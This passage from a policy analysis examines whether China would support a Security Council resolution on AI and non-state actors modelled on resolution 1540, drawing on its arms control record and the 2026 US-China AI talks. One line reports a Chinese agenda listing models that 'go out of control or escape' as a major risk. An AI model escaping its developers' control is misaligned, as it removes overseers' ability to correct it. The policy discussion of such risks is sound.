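An AI counterpart to resolution 1540 would closely resemble it in some ways. It would have the same target, non-state actors seeking WMD, and could also require governments to pass and enforce their own laws. China has accepted this approach for more than 20 years and still praises the resolution. Its conduct in 2004 also suggests that it objects much less to a duty to legislate than to foreigners enforcing the resulting laws.

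But 2004 was an unusually favourable year. The attacks of 11 September were recent, and Khan had publicly confessed to nuclear smuggling in February, during the negotiations. No comparable AI case exists. China was also trying to join the nonproliferation system. It entered one supplier group that year and applied to another, and it was hosting talks on North Korea's nuclear programme that the United States wanted to succeed.

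China's economy has grown from about a sixth the size of America's in 2004, when resolution 1540 was adopted, to nearly two-thirds today, at market exchange rates. China is also now one of the two leading producers of AI, so a resolution on AI that might once have looked like a modest request to a developing country would regulate one of its most important industries.

Relations between China and the United States have deteriorated so far that disagreement over export controls, which China accepted in the resolution itself, could help delay the Committee's routine programme of work in 2025. That is a bad sign for a new binding text, where much more would be at stake. Russia, which helped initiate the resolution in 2004, now resists adding digital subjects to the Committee's work, so China might not have to object itself.

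A navy can interdict a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Governments could take roughly equivalent steps with AI, such as ordering a cloud company to cut off a foreign customer, seizing servers, or making an app store remove a Chinese model. China would probably view a clause encouraging such steps much as it viewed the word "interdict" in 2004, even if the clause only called on states to cooperate.

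Resolution 1540 contained no inspections, so China could leave objections about inspection to Pakistan. Under binding AI rules, inspection could become a problem for China itself. A duty to test advanced AI models would require deciding who does the testing and who sees the results. If foreigners were involved, Chinese companies would be among the few in the world with advanced models to show them, and both the companies and their government would want to protect trade secrets.

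China also has more reason to object to the Security Council making law for all states, now that it presents itself as the champion of developing countries in AI governance and has founded WAICO with dozens of them. Pakistan, which made this objection most forcefully in 2004, is on the Council again, but its term ends on 31 December 2026. If a draft resolution came up in 2027, China would have to make the argument itself or find another member to make it.

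## When China accepts legally binding arms control

A treaty avoids the complaint that 15 governments are legislating for everyone. China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties, according to the 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office, so it doesn't object to binding rules in general. But a government risks nothing by calling for a treaty if the treaty wouldn't restrict its own weapons or if it expects another country to block the talks. China's record on chemical, biological and autonomous weapons includes both kinds of support.

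### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Almost every country has joined. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply. By the end of 2024 they had carried out 701 on-site inspections in China, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The white paper says no other country has had as many.

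Most industrial inspections check a declaration. Every year, governments tell the OPCW which of their plants handle chemicals of concern, and in what amounts. The treaty covers four groups:

- Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have almost no civilian use. States may keep only small amounts, for example for research or for testing protective gear.
- Schedule 2 chemicals have limited civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, goes into inks but also into mustard gas.
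- Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are dangerous but industry uses them in bulk, in this case to make plastics.
- Many other organic chemicals appear on no schedule, but large plants that make them could often switch to something worse.

Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, talk to staff and sometimes take samples. They check whether any chemicals are missing and whether the plant makes anything undeclared, especially a Schedule 1 chemical.

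The treaty also protects the plants being inspected. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice and a Schedule 3 site five days. Visits to Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants normally last no more than a day, and no country has to accept more than 20 of them a year. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential, and companies can shield equipment unrelated to the inspection. The annual limit partly explains why China has averaged only about 18 industrial inspections a year despite its huge chemical industry.

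The convention also allows challenge inspections, which are much tougher than routine ones. Any member can demand a search of any site in another member state, declared or not, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. China accepted this when it joined, but no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. The 701 inspections are therefore good evidence that China tolerates routine checks at declared sites, but we can't infer much from them about how it would react to a search it didn't want.

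China also benefits from the convention because it obliges Japan to provide the money, experts and equipment to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons its army left in China at the end of the Second World War. These weapons have caused more than 2,000 poisonings since then, according to the white paper. Japan has missed four deadlines, and China pressed it again at the members' annual meeting on 25 November 2026, according to CGTN's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Some of the 193 inspections outside civilian industry presumably took place where these weapons are stored or destroyed.

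China becomes less cooperative when the OPCW assigns blame. In 2018 it voted against letting the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in October 2025 Shen said that attribution efforts beyond the convention's mandate should be avoided. He criticised inspections more mildly, saying the system should be more "efficient, balanced and sustainable". This is to be expected, since China receives more inspections than any other country.

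### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 and has 189 parties but no inspectors. China joined in November 1984, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). In the white paper, China asks for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". Shen called such a mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance.

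From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch violators but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks needed consensus, so they stopped. Other governments, including China's, had also disliked parts of the draft, but after the American rejection they didn't have to say whether they would accept all of it.

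The United States had a technical reason to object, though it may have had others. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for diverted material by comparing the tonnes that enter with the tonnes that leave. This is harder with microbes because they multiply, so a missing vial may matter more than a missing tonne of chemicals. The same fermenter can also grow a vaccine or a weapon. Supporters of verification reply that inspections can be useful without catching every violation, because anyone running a secret programme would have to hide it from inspectors, keep false records consistent and trust more people to stay quiet.

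In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with a mandate that included "possible legally binding measures" (Arms Control Today, 2024). By late August 2026 delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' daily reports from the meetings, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027.

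The talks are further from a protocol than that percentage suggests. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a longtime observer of the BWC talks, describes the draft as of December 2025. On verification, the draft would mainly create another working group to discuss measures that might or might not be binding. Governments have fought for decades over the issues that remain open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists transfer controls among the most contested issues, so the dispute over peaceful uses is part of these talks too.

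China doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the verification text. China's most visible dispute was over the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that Chinese scientists developed with foreign colleagues. The United States proposed deleting the reference to them. China had wanted the group to "endorse" the guidelines and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Delegates did much of the bargaining in private, so outsiders can't tell whether China pushed as hard for verification as it did for the guidelines.

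For a while the American position seemed to be changing. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the parties to use the opportunity rather than scrutinize the details. The Trench found that there were very few details. The United States submitted no paper on the idea, and when a senior State Department official presented it in Geneva that December, he mentioned verification only at the end and didn't connect it with AI. After the United States raised questions about "legally-binding" in August 2026, China can still call for a binding protocol with little risk that one will be adopted soon.

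The United States also doubts that China obeys the existing convention. Its 2022 compliance report said that China had carried out offensive biological weapons work until 1987, more than two years after joining, and had failed for years to disclose its full extent. The report also said that Chinese officials had refused for a second year to meet American counterparts about these concerns, according to The Washington Times (2022). The 2024 report raised military research on marine toxins. The next report, the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), said that China's military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military uses and was using AI in the work, according to The Washington Times (2025).

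The Chinese Foreign Ministry says that China has always carried out all its obligations under the convention "in an earnest manner", a general denial that doesn't explain the toxin research. But the convention allows research for protective purposes, and "potential military uses" could describe defensive work in many countries, including the United States. The historical charge is more serious, since an offensive programme after 1984 would have been a clear violation. Neither government has published enough for an outsider to settle the matter, and the convention has no inspectors who could, which is a decent argument for the protocol that China says it wants.

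China's approach to investigations after an attack is harder to interpret. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to look into alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. China has nominated experts and laboratories for this mechanism and led laboratory tests for it in 2022 and 2024. In October 2026 it joined Russia and 16 other states in asking for a review of the mechanism's guidelines, as 闫 (2026) reported in *中俄等18国发表联合声明*. Nobody has updated the guidelines since 1990, apart from some technical appendices, so the request seems reasonable. But a review would also give governments that dislike independent investigations a chance to add conditions.

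### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments discuss such weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus. China first backed a ban in April 2018, but its diplomats said the ban should cover only the use of these weapons, which would have left states free to develop and build them.

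In a July 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war. The unacceptable ones have five basic characteristics:

1. They carry enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
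4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. They learn on their own and expand their abilities beyond what humans expected.

The paper describes what unacceptable weapons "should include", which suggests that a weapon must have all five characteristics. Hardly any does. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Many campaigners see it as an early autonomous weapon. The table compares it with a modern drone swarm and, as an extreme case, an ordinary landmine:

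| Characteristic | Landmine | Harpy drone | Swarm with a recall button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes, once laid | Yes, once launched | Possibly |
| Nobody can stop it | Usually | Apparently, in early versions | No |
| Kills regardless of target | Yes | No, it attacks radars | No, if it can recognise targets |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No, if training ends before launch |

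Landmines are indiscriminate, but they fall outside China's proposed ban because they don't learn. A swarm that hunts people by itself also falls outside it if a commander can call the swarm back. The ban would cover only autonomous weapons that kill indiscriminately, can't be switched off and keep changing in ways their owners didn't foresee. No sensible general would want such a weapon, because it would endanger his own troops as much as the enemy.

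One argument for starting with a narrow ban is that military powers won't give up weapons they think they need, so a treaty they all join might do more good than a broad one they ignore. Many governments also favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others, which is roughly how China's scheme works. The disagreement is over which weapons to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all those designed to attack people, which would include the manhunting swarm.

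In October 2025, China's delegates told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that rules on conventional weapons should balance legitimate military needs against humanitarian concerns (*Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*). The five characteristics almost entirely favor military needs.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons reached a decision on 21 November 2026, after 13 years. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But any party could hold out, and Russia did, through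 an all-night session. The conference settled for asking experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

Accounts of the night mostly blame countries other than China. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China wasn't among the seven countries that led the push for a treaty, and it let the weaker mandate pass. In 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which 164 states supported in committee. This record is cautious for a government that says it favours a ban, but China has still engaged with the subject, reaching an understanding with the United States on human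 control of military AI in November 2026.

Requiring consensus suits China. In October 2025 Shen said of the UN's cyber talks that there could be "no exception to the consensus-based approach". Under that rule, China can support a ban in principle and leave Russia or the United States to object. If they stopped objecting, China could still block a definition that covered its own drones.

### What explains the pattern

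At least five things might decide whether China accepts a binding rule. They fit the three cases unevenly:

| Possible explanation | Chemical | Biological | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is open to every state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone carries the same burden | Yes, on paper | Yes, if the protocol resembled the 2001 draft | Yes |
| The definition is narrow | No | No | Yes, in China's version |
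| It costs China's weapons programmes little | Probably | Disputed | Yes, in China's version |
| China can expect Washington to refuse | No, the United States joined | Yes | Yes |

China may well insist on universality, but that can't explain the differences, since all three rules would be open to every state. Universality also isn't enough by itself to make China join, since China has stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which is open to every state too.

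*Equal burdens.* China's chemical record fits this explanation. Its legislature approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but it did not formally join until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. That could be a coincidence, because the treaty took effect four days later and both countries wanted to be founding members. On nuclear weapons, China asks for unequal burdens. The white paper says that the states with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first, and that the others should join the talks "when conditions are ripe". China can reasonably point out that its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. But it is expanding that arsenal, so an equal freeze would constrain it more than them. China seems less keen on equal limits when they would stop it from catching up than when they restrain a stronger rival.

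*Narrow definitions* matter for autonomous weapons, where China has programmes to protect. They can't be a general requirement for China to accept a binding treaty, because it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented.

The explanation that fits best is that China accepts binding rules when they do little to restrict its own weapons programmes. It declared no chemical weapons stockpile of its own when it joined the convention, and it keeps both its landmines and its freedom to build autonomous drones. But hundreds of Chinese factories have had to open to foreign inspectors, so China appears willing to put real burdens on civilian industry as long as it doesn't have to give up weapons it values. The biological case could support or weaken this explanation, depending on whether the State Department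 is right about Chinese military laboratories.

China seems to have made some proposals expecting Washington to refuse them. It already promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1994 it sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty that would bind all five to that promise. It repeated the idea in July 2024. Such a treaty would require a large change in America's declared policy but none in China's. China can also use American refusals in debate. In October 2026 Sun told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that American double standards and withdrawals from treaties were the "fundamental cause" of the stalemate in arms control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

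Countries other than the United States can also block treaties that China supports. China backs a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, but insists that it be negotiated only in the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan has blocked negotiations for years.

### Telling sincere support from costless support

A government's support for a rule is good evidence of its intentions if the rule would restrain something the government does or might want to do and has a real chance of taking effect. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention clearly meets both conditions. China joined when the treaty was about to enter into force with the United States as a member, and it has accepted inspections ever since.

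China's support for a ban on autonomous weapons is almost no evidence that it would accept binding limits on weapons it wants. The ban would cover weapons that China has no reason to build, and other governments were blocking a treaty anyway. China may sincerely oppose these weapons, but a government that planned to keep every drone it had could make the same statement.

China's call for a biological weapons protocol is harder to judge. Proper inspections could be a real burden for China, particularly if the American allegations are true, whereas its proposed ban on unacceptable weapons would constrain it little. China also has reasons to mean it. Japan attacked it with biological weapons during the Second World War, and its chemical industry already undergoes inspections. But the call is hard to trust because the United States has blocked a protocol for 25 years, so China has been able to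 support one without having to accept its inspections.

China could clear up much of the doubt without waiting for Washington. It could publish a full draft protocol specifying which laboratories inspectors may visit and how much notice they must give. It could invite foreign experts to a trial inspection at a military biology institute, or hold a meeting to answer the State Department's questions about toxins. Each of these steps would require China to give something up, and the United States couldn't veto any of them. A change in American policy would be an even better test, because China would then have to accept or reject an actual text.

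As in the chemical case, an AI counterpart to resolution 1540 would leave governments' own weapons programmes alone and put most of its burden on civilian companies, a burden China has accepted before. But inspections would be riskier for AI developers than for chemical companies, because someone with full access to a model's files could copy the whole product onto a few disks. Notice periods and promises of confidentiality might not reassure a Chinese developer about that risk.

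American hostility to central control of AI makes Chinese support for a binding treaty harder to interpret. If Washington looked likely to veto a draft, China could praise it without expecting to be bound by it. The treaty's sponsors would learn more by getting American agreement first and then asking China. They could also ask China for something it can do alone, such as letting foreign experts test whether one of its leading models would help someone make chemical weapons.

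## Talks with the United States on AI and non-state actors

In 2003 and 2004 the five permanent members worked on resolution 1540 for about five months before the United States gave a draft to the full Security Council. A similar resolution on AI would probably start the same way. China and the United States each have a veto, and their companies make most of the leading models, so a draft would have a good chance of being adopted if the two had already agreed on it and almost none if either disliked it.

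China and the United States talked about AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, an American official said the aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Chinese officials have described the talks differently.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

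The promise was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted a computer to make that decision. It wasn't binding, and neither side could check whether the other kept it. But both governments published the commitment, and in its account of the meeting the White House also mentioned that each had co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI that year. The two countries have therefore combined bilateral talks with support for non-binding UN texts before. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to AFP.

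### May: a "protocol" or a dialogue

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a few weeks after the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might exploit it. On 14 May Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI. He stressed that it should stop non-state actors from getting "a hold of these models". Five days later Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. AFP took this as confirmation of Bessent's remarks, but Guo confirmed only that the two sides would talk. He spoke about developing and governing AI for the benefit of humanity and didn't mention non-state actors.

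The American position was also less firm than Bessent made it sound. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Washington research organisation CSIS, noted a week later that China had announced a dialogue, without a date, and that the United States had issued no similar statement. Bessent used the word "protocol" in a television interview. In diplomacy the word can mean a binding agreement, but he published no text and may have meant only a set of shared practices.

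In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support agreed practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. Her argument is mostly about hacking, though, and a government that wants help against hackers may not want a rule on nerve agents.

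Bessent's wording also posed problems for China. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Taken literally, a promise to keep "these models" from non-state actors would end that practice for the most capable ones. Resolution 1540 is easier to accept because it forbids help with particular weapons. A private company can also be a non-state actor, so Chinese officials might have suspected the rule would keep American models from Chinese firms as well as terrorists.

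In *Beyond Taiwan, a ‘Decent Peace’ at the Trump-Xi Summit*, Froman (2026), who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, called the proposed protocol a worthy effort but criticised it because it didn't seem to cover China's own use of AI in military or cyber operations. That omission is more of an advantage for winning China's vote, since China has accepted binding rules most readily when they didn't restrict its own military programmes.

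### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and this time the two governments published nearly identical accounts. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The main difference was that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements, explains that Trump dislikes the term AI.

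The two governments reached this agreement by leaving out non-state actors. Neither side's announcement of the dialogue and channel mentioned them or weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist's misuse of a model could still count as an "incident", but the governments hadn't said what would count. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

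The most detailed Chinese account of the plans for November came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side and set out three subjects:

- what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control
- which incidents the two governments should report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should follow if one of them doesn't
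- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI, and let more countries be heard.

The examples are models that go out of control or escape, deepfakes, and threats to public safety. Weapons and non-state actors don't appear. The second item is surprisingly firm in calling for constraints on a government that fails to report. But the account isn't an official statement, and it may have been meant to test reactions.

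Trade officials seem to be running these talks. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). A Security Council draft on WMD would go to the foreign ministry's arms control department, whose officials may have had little part in what He and Bessent discussed. If China meant the dialogue to produce a nonproliferation text, it would more likely have put its nonproliferation officials in charge, although the two groups can talk to each other and He is senior enough to settle a disagreement.

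### November: Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest part of the talks to an AI resolution, which would need some agreement on what makes a good test. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

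Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the two men's approaches as opposites. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement that Xinhua didn't mention. All three reports can be true if the guardrails are voluntary and apply only to the two countries.

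The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it's hard to tell how far because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations, which would not normally include a drone picking out and killing one soldier. Xinhua's report has only Xi's general phrase about human control. Under either wording, the agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not contribute to a rule on terrorists.

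The accounts compare as follows:

| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep advanced models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions; no global regulation | Coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control |

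Chinese officials didn't mention non-state actors or WMD in any of these accounts of the AI talks, though the accounts are short and leave out much of what leaders discuss. China has been willing to connect AI, terrorists and WMD at the UN, as Fu did in the Security Council in March 2026, but has not publicly done so with Washington. Perhaps it regards the subject as a matter for the UN, or perhaps it disliked Bessent's version.

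Proliferation did come up in Shenzhen, at a separate meeting between Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin on the same day. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three presidents promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons". They gave no timetable. The Chinese text, in China National Radio's *中俄美元首和平宣言* (2026), has the same commitment and doesn't mention AI, chemical weapons, biological weapons or non-state actors. According to China National Radio's *习近平主持中俄美元首会晤* (2026), only Putin raised international cooperation on governing AI, which is slightly encouraging given Russia's resistance to digital subjects in the 1540 Committee.

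Three of the five permanent members have agreed to discuss nuclear proliferation, and two of those three have agreed to discuss AI. They could combine the subjects fairly easily, but no one appears to have proposed it.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still discussed what the two governments should talk about next, and the article's caption said the next session was due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. Officials may have met without saying so, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that the summit would advance the dialogue.

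The dialogue has produced no published results, such as a list of incidents to report, a shared scale of risk or a common test. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to settle.

Abiri, a legal scholar, argues that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A warning that someone has used a model to make a pathogen would be useful, but by then the person might already have the pathogen. The same point applies to a Council resolution.

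### Groundwork or substitute

The talks could help the two countries prepare a common draft resolution. A resolution requiring governments to test advanced models would have to specify which models to test and for what dangers, and the two sides planned to discuss how to grade risks and test models. Agreement on these points would save months of negotiation at the UN. The subjects listed by 玉渊谭天 also included giving more countries a say, so at least some people in Beijing want the discussion to extend beyond the two governments.

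The talks could also be replacing binding rules. If Washington can warn Beijing about a dangerous model by telephone, it has less need for a resolution that would impose duties on American companies. The channel does not require either government to pass a law, report to a committee or let anyone else see what it is doing. The private dialogue also benefits China by giving it equal status, as one of what Bessent called the world's "two AI superpowers", without placing duties on its developers.

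For now the talks look more like a substitute for binding rules than a step toward them. The one American proposal that resembled UN Security Council Resolution 1540 was Bessent's protocol, and by September it no longer appeared in the published agreements. What remains in them mostly concerns accidents and misunderstandings between the two governments. I would give this change of subject more weight than either side's intentions, because officials who wanted a common draft would have had to keep non-state actors on the agenda.

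China presents itself as the champion of developing countries, so it would also find it awkward to bring the UN a draft it had written privately with the United States. Guancha's *中俄美联手释放和平信号，谁在焦虑？谁将受益？* (2026), in which Chinese, Russian and Western scholars discuss the three-way summit, concluded that three powers have neither the strength nor the legitimacy to decide for the world. That objection would apply even more strongly to two powers. China might therefore prefer to settle the difficult points with the United States and have a country such as Brazil or Indonesia propose the draft.

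### What American refusal does for China

As long as Trump rejects global regulation, any government with a draft resolution has to expect an American veto. It will probably not introduce the draft, so China will never have to vote on it. Xi can call for coordination on AI safety, and Chinese diplomats can call for rules made through the UN, without committing Chinese companies to anything.

Without an American push, China also has no reason to reveal its objections to an AI text or make concessions to settle them. In 2004, by contrast, the United States wanted a resolution badly enough to keep negotiating, and China had to name the word it couldn't accept.

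China could exploit the situation further by submitting a binding draft of its own and making the United States veto it in public, which would embarrass Washington in front of the developing countries that China is courting. It may have held back because relations with Trump are unusually warm, but the simpler explanation is that it doesn't want the Council to write binding AI rules. Fu asked for rules with broad consensus, which governments other than the United States could also prevent.

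American policy may be less fixed than Trump's remarks suggest. George W. Bush's administration rejected the biological weapons protocol, yet two years later it asked the Security Council for what became resolution 1540. It did not want inspectors in American laboratories, but it was willing to require other governments to police smugglers. Trump could likewise distinguish between regulating AI companies and stopping terrorists, especially after a serious attack or a near miss. Bessent's remark in May shows that the second idea already has some support in the administration.

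If that happened, China would have to negotiate over actual wording, probably in a hurry, with a government that describes Chinese AI as part of the danger. In the 20 November interview in which he praised the agreement on military decisions, Bessent said America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Chinese diplomats would read an American draft on non-state actors with that remark in mind, and would look first for any clause that treated releasing a Chinese open model as helping terrorists.

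## A draft resolution tested clause by clause

China rarely uses its veto in the Security Council, and rarely alone. From 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat, to September 2025, it vetoed 20 proposals, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Since the UN's founding, the United States has cast 94 vetoes and Russia, counting the Soviet Union, 155. China was the only permanent member to vote no in three of its 20 vetoes: on Bangladesh's UN membership in 1972, and on UN missions in Guatemala in 1997 and Macedonia in 1999, two countries whose ties with Taiwan it resented.

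Russia joined all 16 vetoes that China cast between 2007 and September 2025. Ten concerned Syria, according to *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025). In April 2026 the two governments vetoed another draft, on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CGTN's *China, Russia veto UN draft on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

China follows Russia less often than that suggests. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) notes that China often abstains when Russia vetoes alone. The SCProcedure table lists 22 proposals between 2009 and September 2025 that Russia alone among the permanent members voted against. China abstained on 20 of them and voted for the other two. If Russia vetoed an AI resolution, China would therefore probably abstain, and its willingness to block the text itself would remain unclear.

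### How China votes on weapons of mass destruction

| Date | Subject | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Destroying Syria's chemical weapons | Yes | Adopted unanimously |
| February 2017 | Sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | No | China and Russia vetoed it |
| April 2017 to April 2018 | Five drafts condemning or investigating chemical attacks in Syria | Abstained | Russia vetoed them |
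| June to December 2017 | Four resolutions tightening sanctions on North Korea | Yes | Adopted unanimously |
| May 2022 | More sanctions on North Korea | No | China and Russia vetoed it |
| March 2024 | Renewing the experts who monitored those sanctions | Abstained | Russia vetoed it |
| April 2024 | Keeping WMD out of outer space | Abstained | Russia vetoed it |

In 2017 North Korea tested a nuclear device and its first intercontinental missiles, and China voted for every new round of sanctions. The December resolution committed the UN Security Council to cut North Korea's oil supply further if it launched another such missile. North Korea did so in 2022. The United States drafted a resolution imposing the cuts, and China vetoed it, arguing that more sanctions would not solve the problem.

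China did something similar over Syria. In 2013 it voted for a resolution that promised measures under Chapter VII if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, China voted against them, saying the investigation was still under way. In both cases it accepted a rule and a promise of penalties, then vetoed the penalties. The sponsors of an AI resolution could probably get China to accept a vague promise of future enforcement, but they couldn't rely on it to vote for penalties later.

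Worsening relations with Washington also help explain China's change of position on North Korea. But in November 2022, six months after its North Korea veto, China still voted to extend the resolution 1540 Committee for ten years. That vote is a better guide to how China would treat a rule on terrorists than its votes on North Korea and Syria, which concerned governments, one of them China's neighbour and ally.

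The 2024 vote on outer space shows how China might bargain. The United States and Japan proposed a Council resolution reaffirming the existing ban on putting WMD in orbit. China and Russia proposed an amendment covering all weapons in space, a cause they had promoted for years. The amendment failed, with seven votes on each side, and China abstained on the original draft. China could try to add its complaint about export controls to an AI text in the same way, and abstain if that failed.

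### What China has told the Council about AI

China raised the subject early, hosting an informal meeting of Council members on emerging technologies in 2021. Zhang reminded the Council of this in a July 2023 speech, in which he called for evaluating AI systems throughout their life cycle. He said leading companies should have clear lines of accountability and avoid developing technologies that risk serious consequences. But he also wanted each country to design its own system of AI governance to suit its stage of development and culture.

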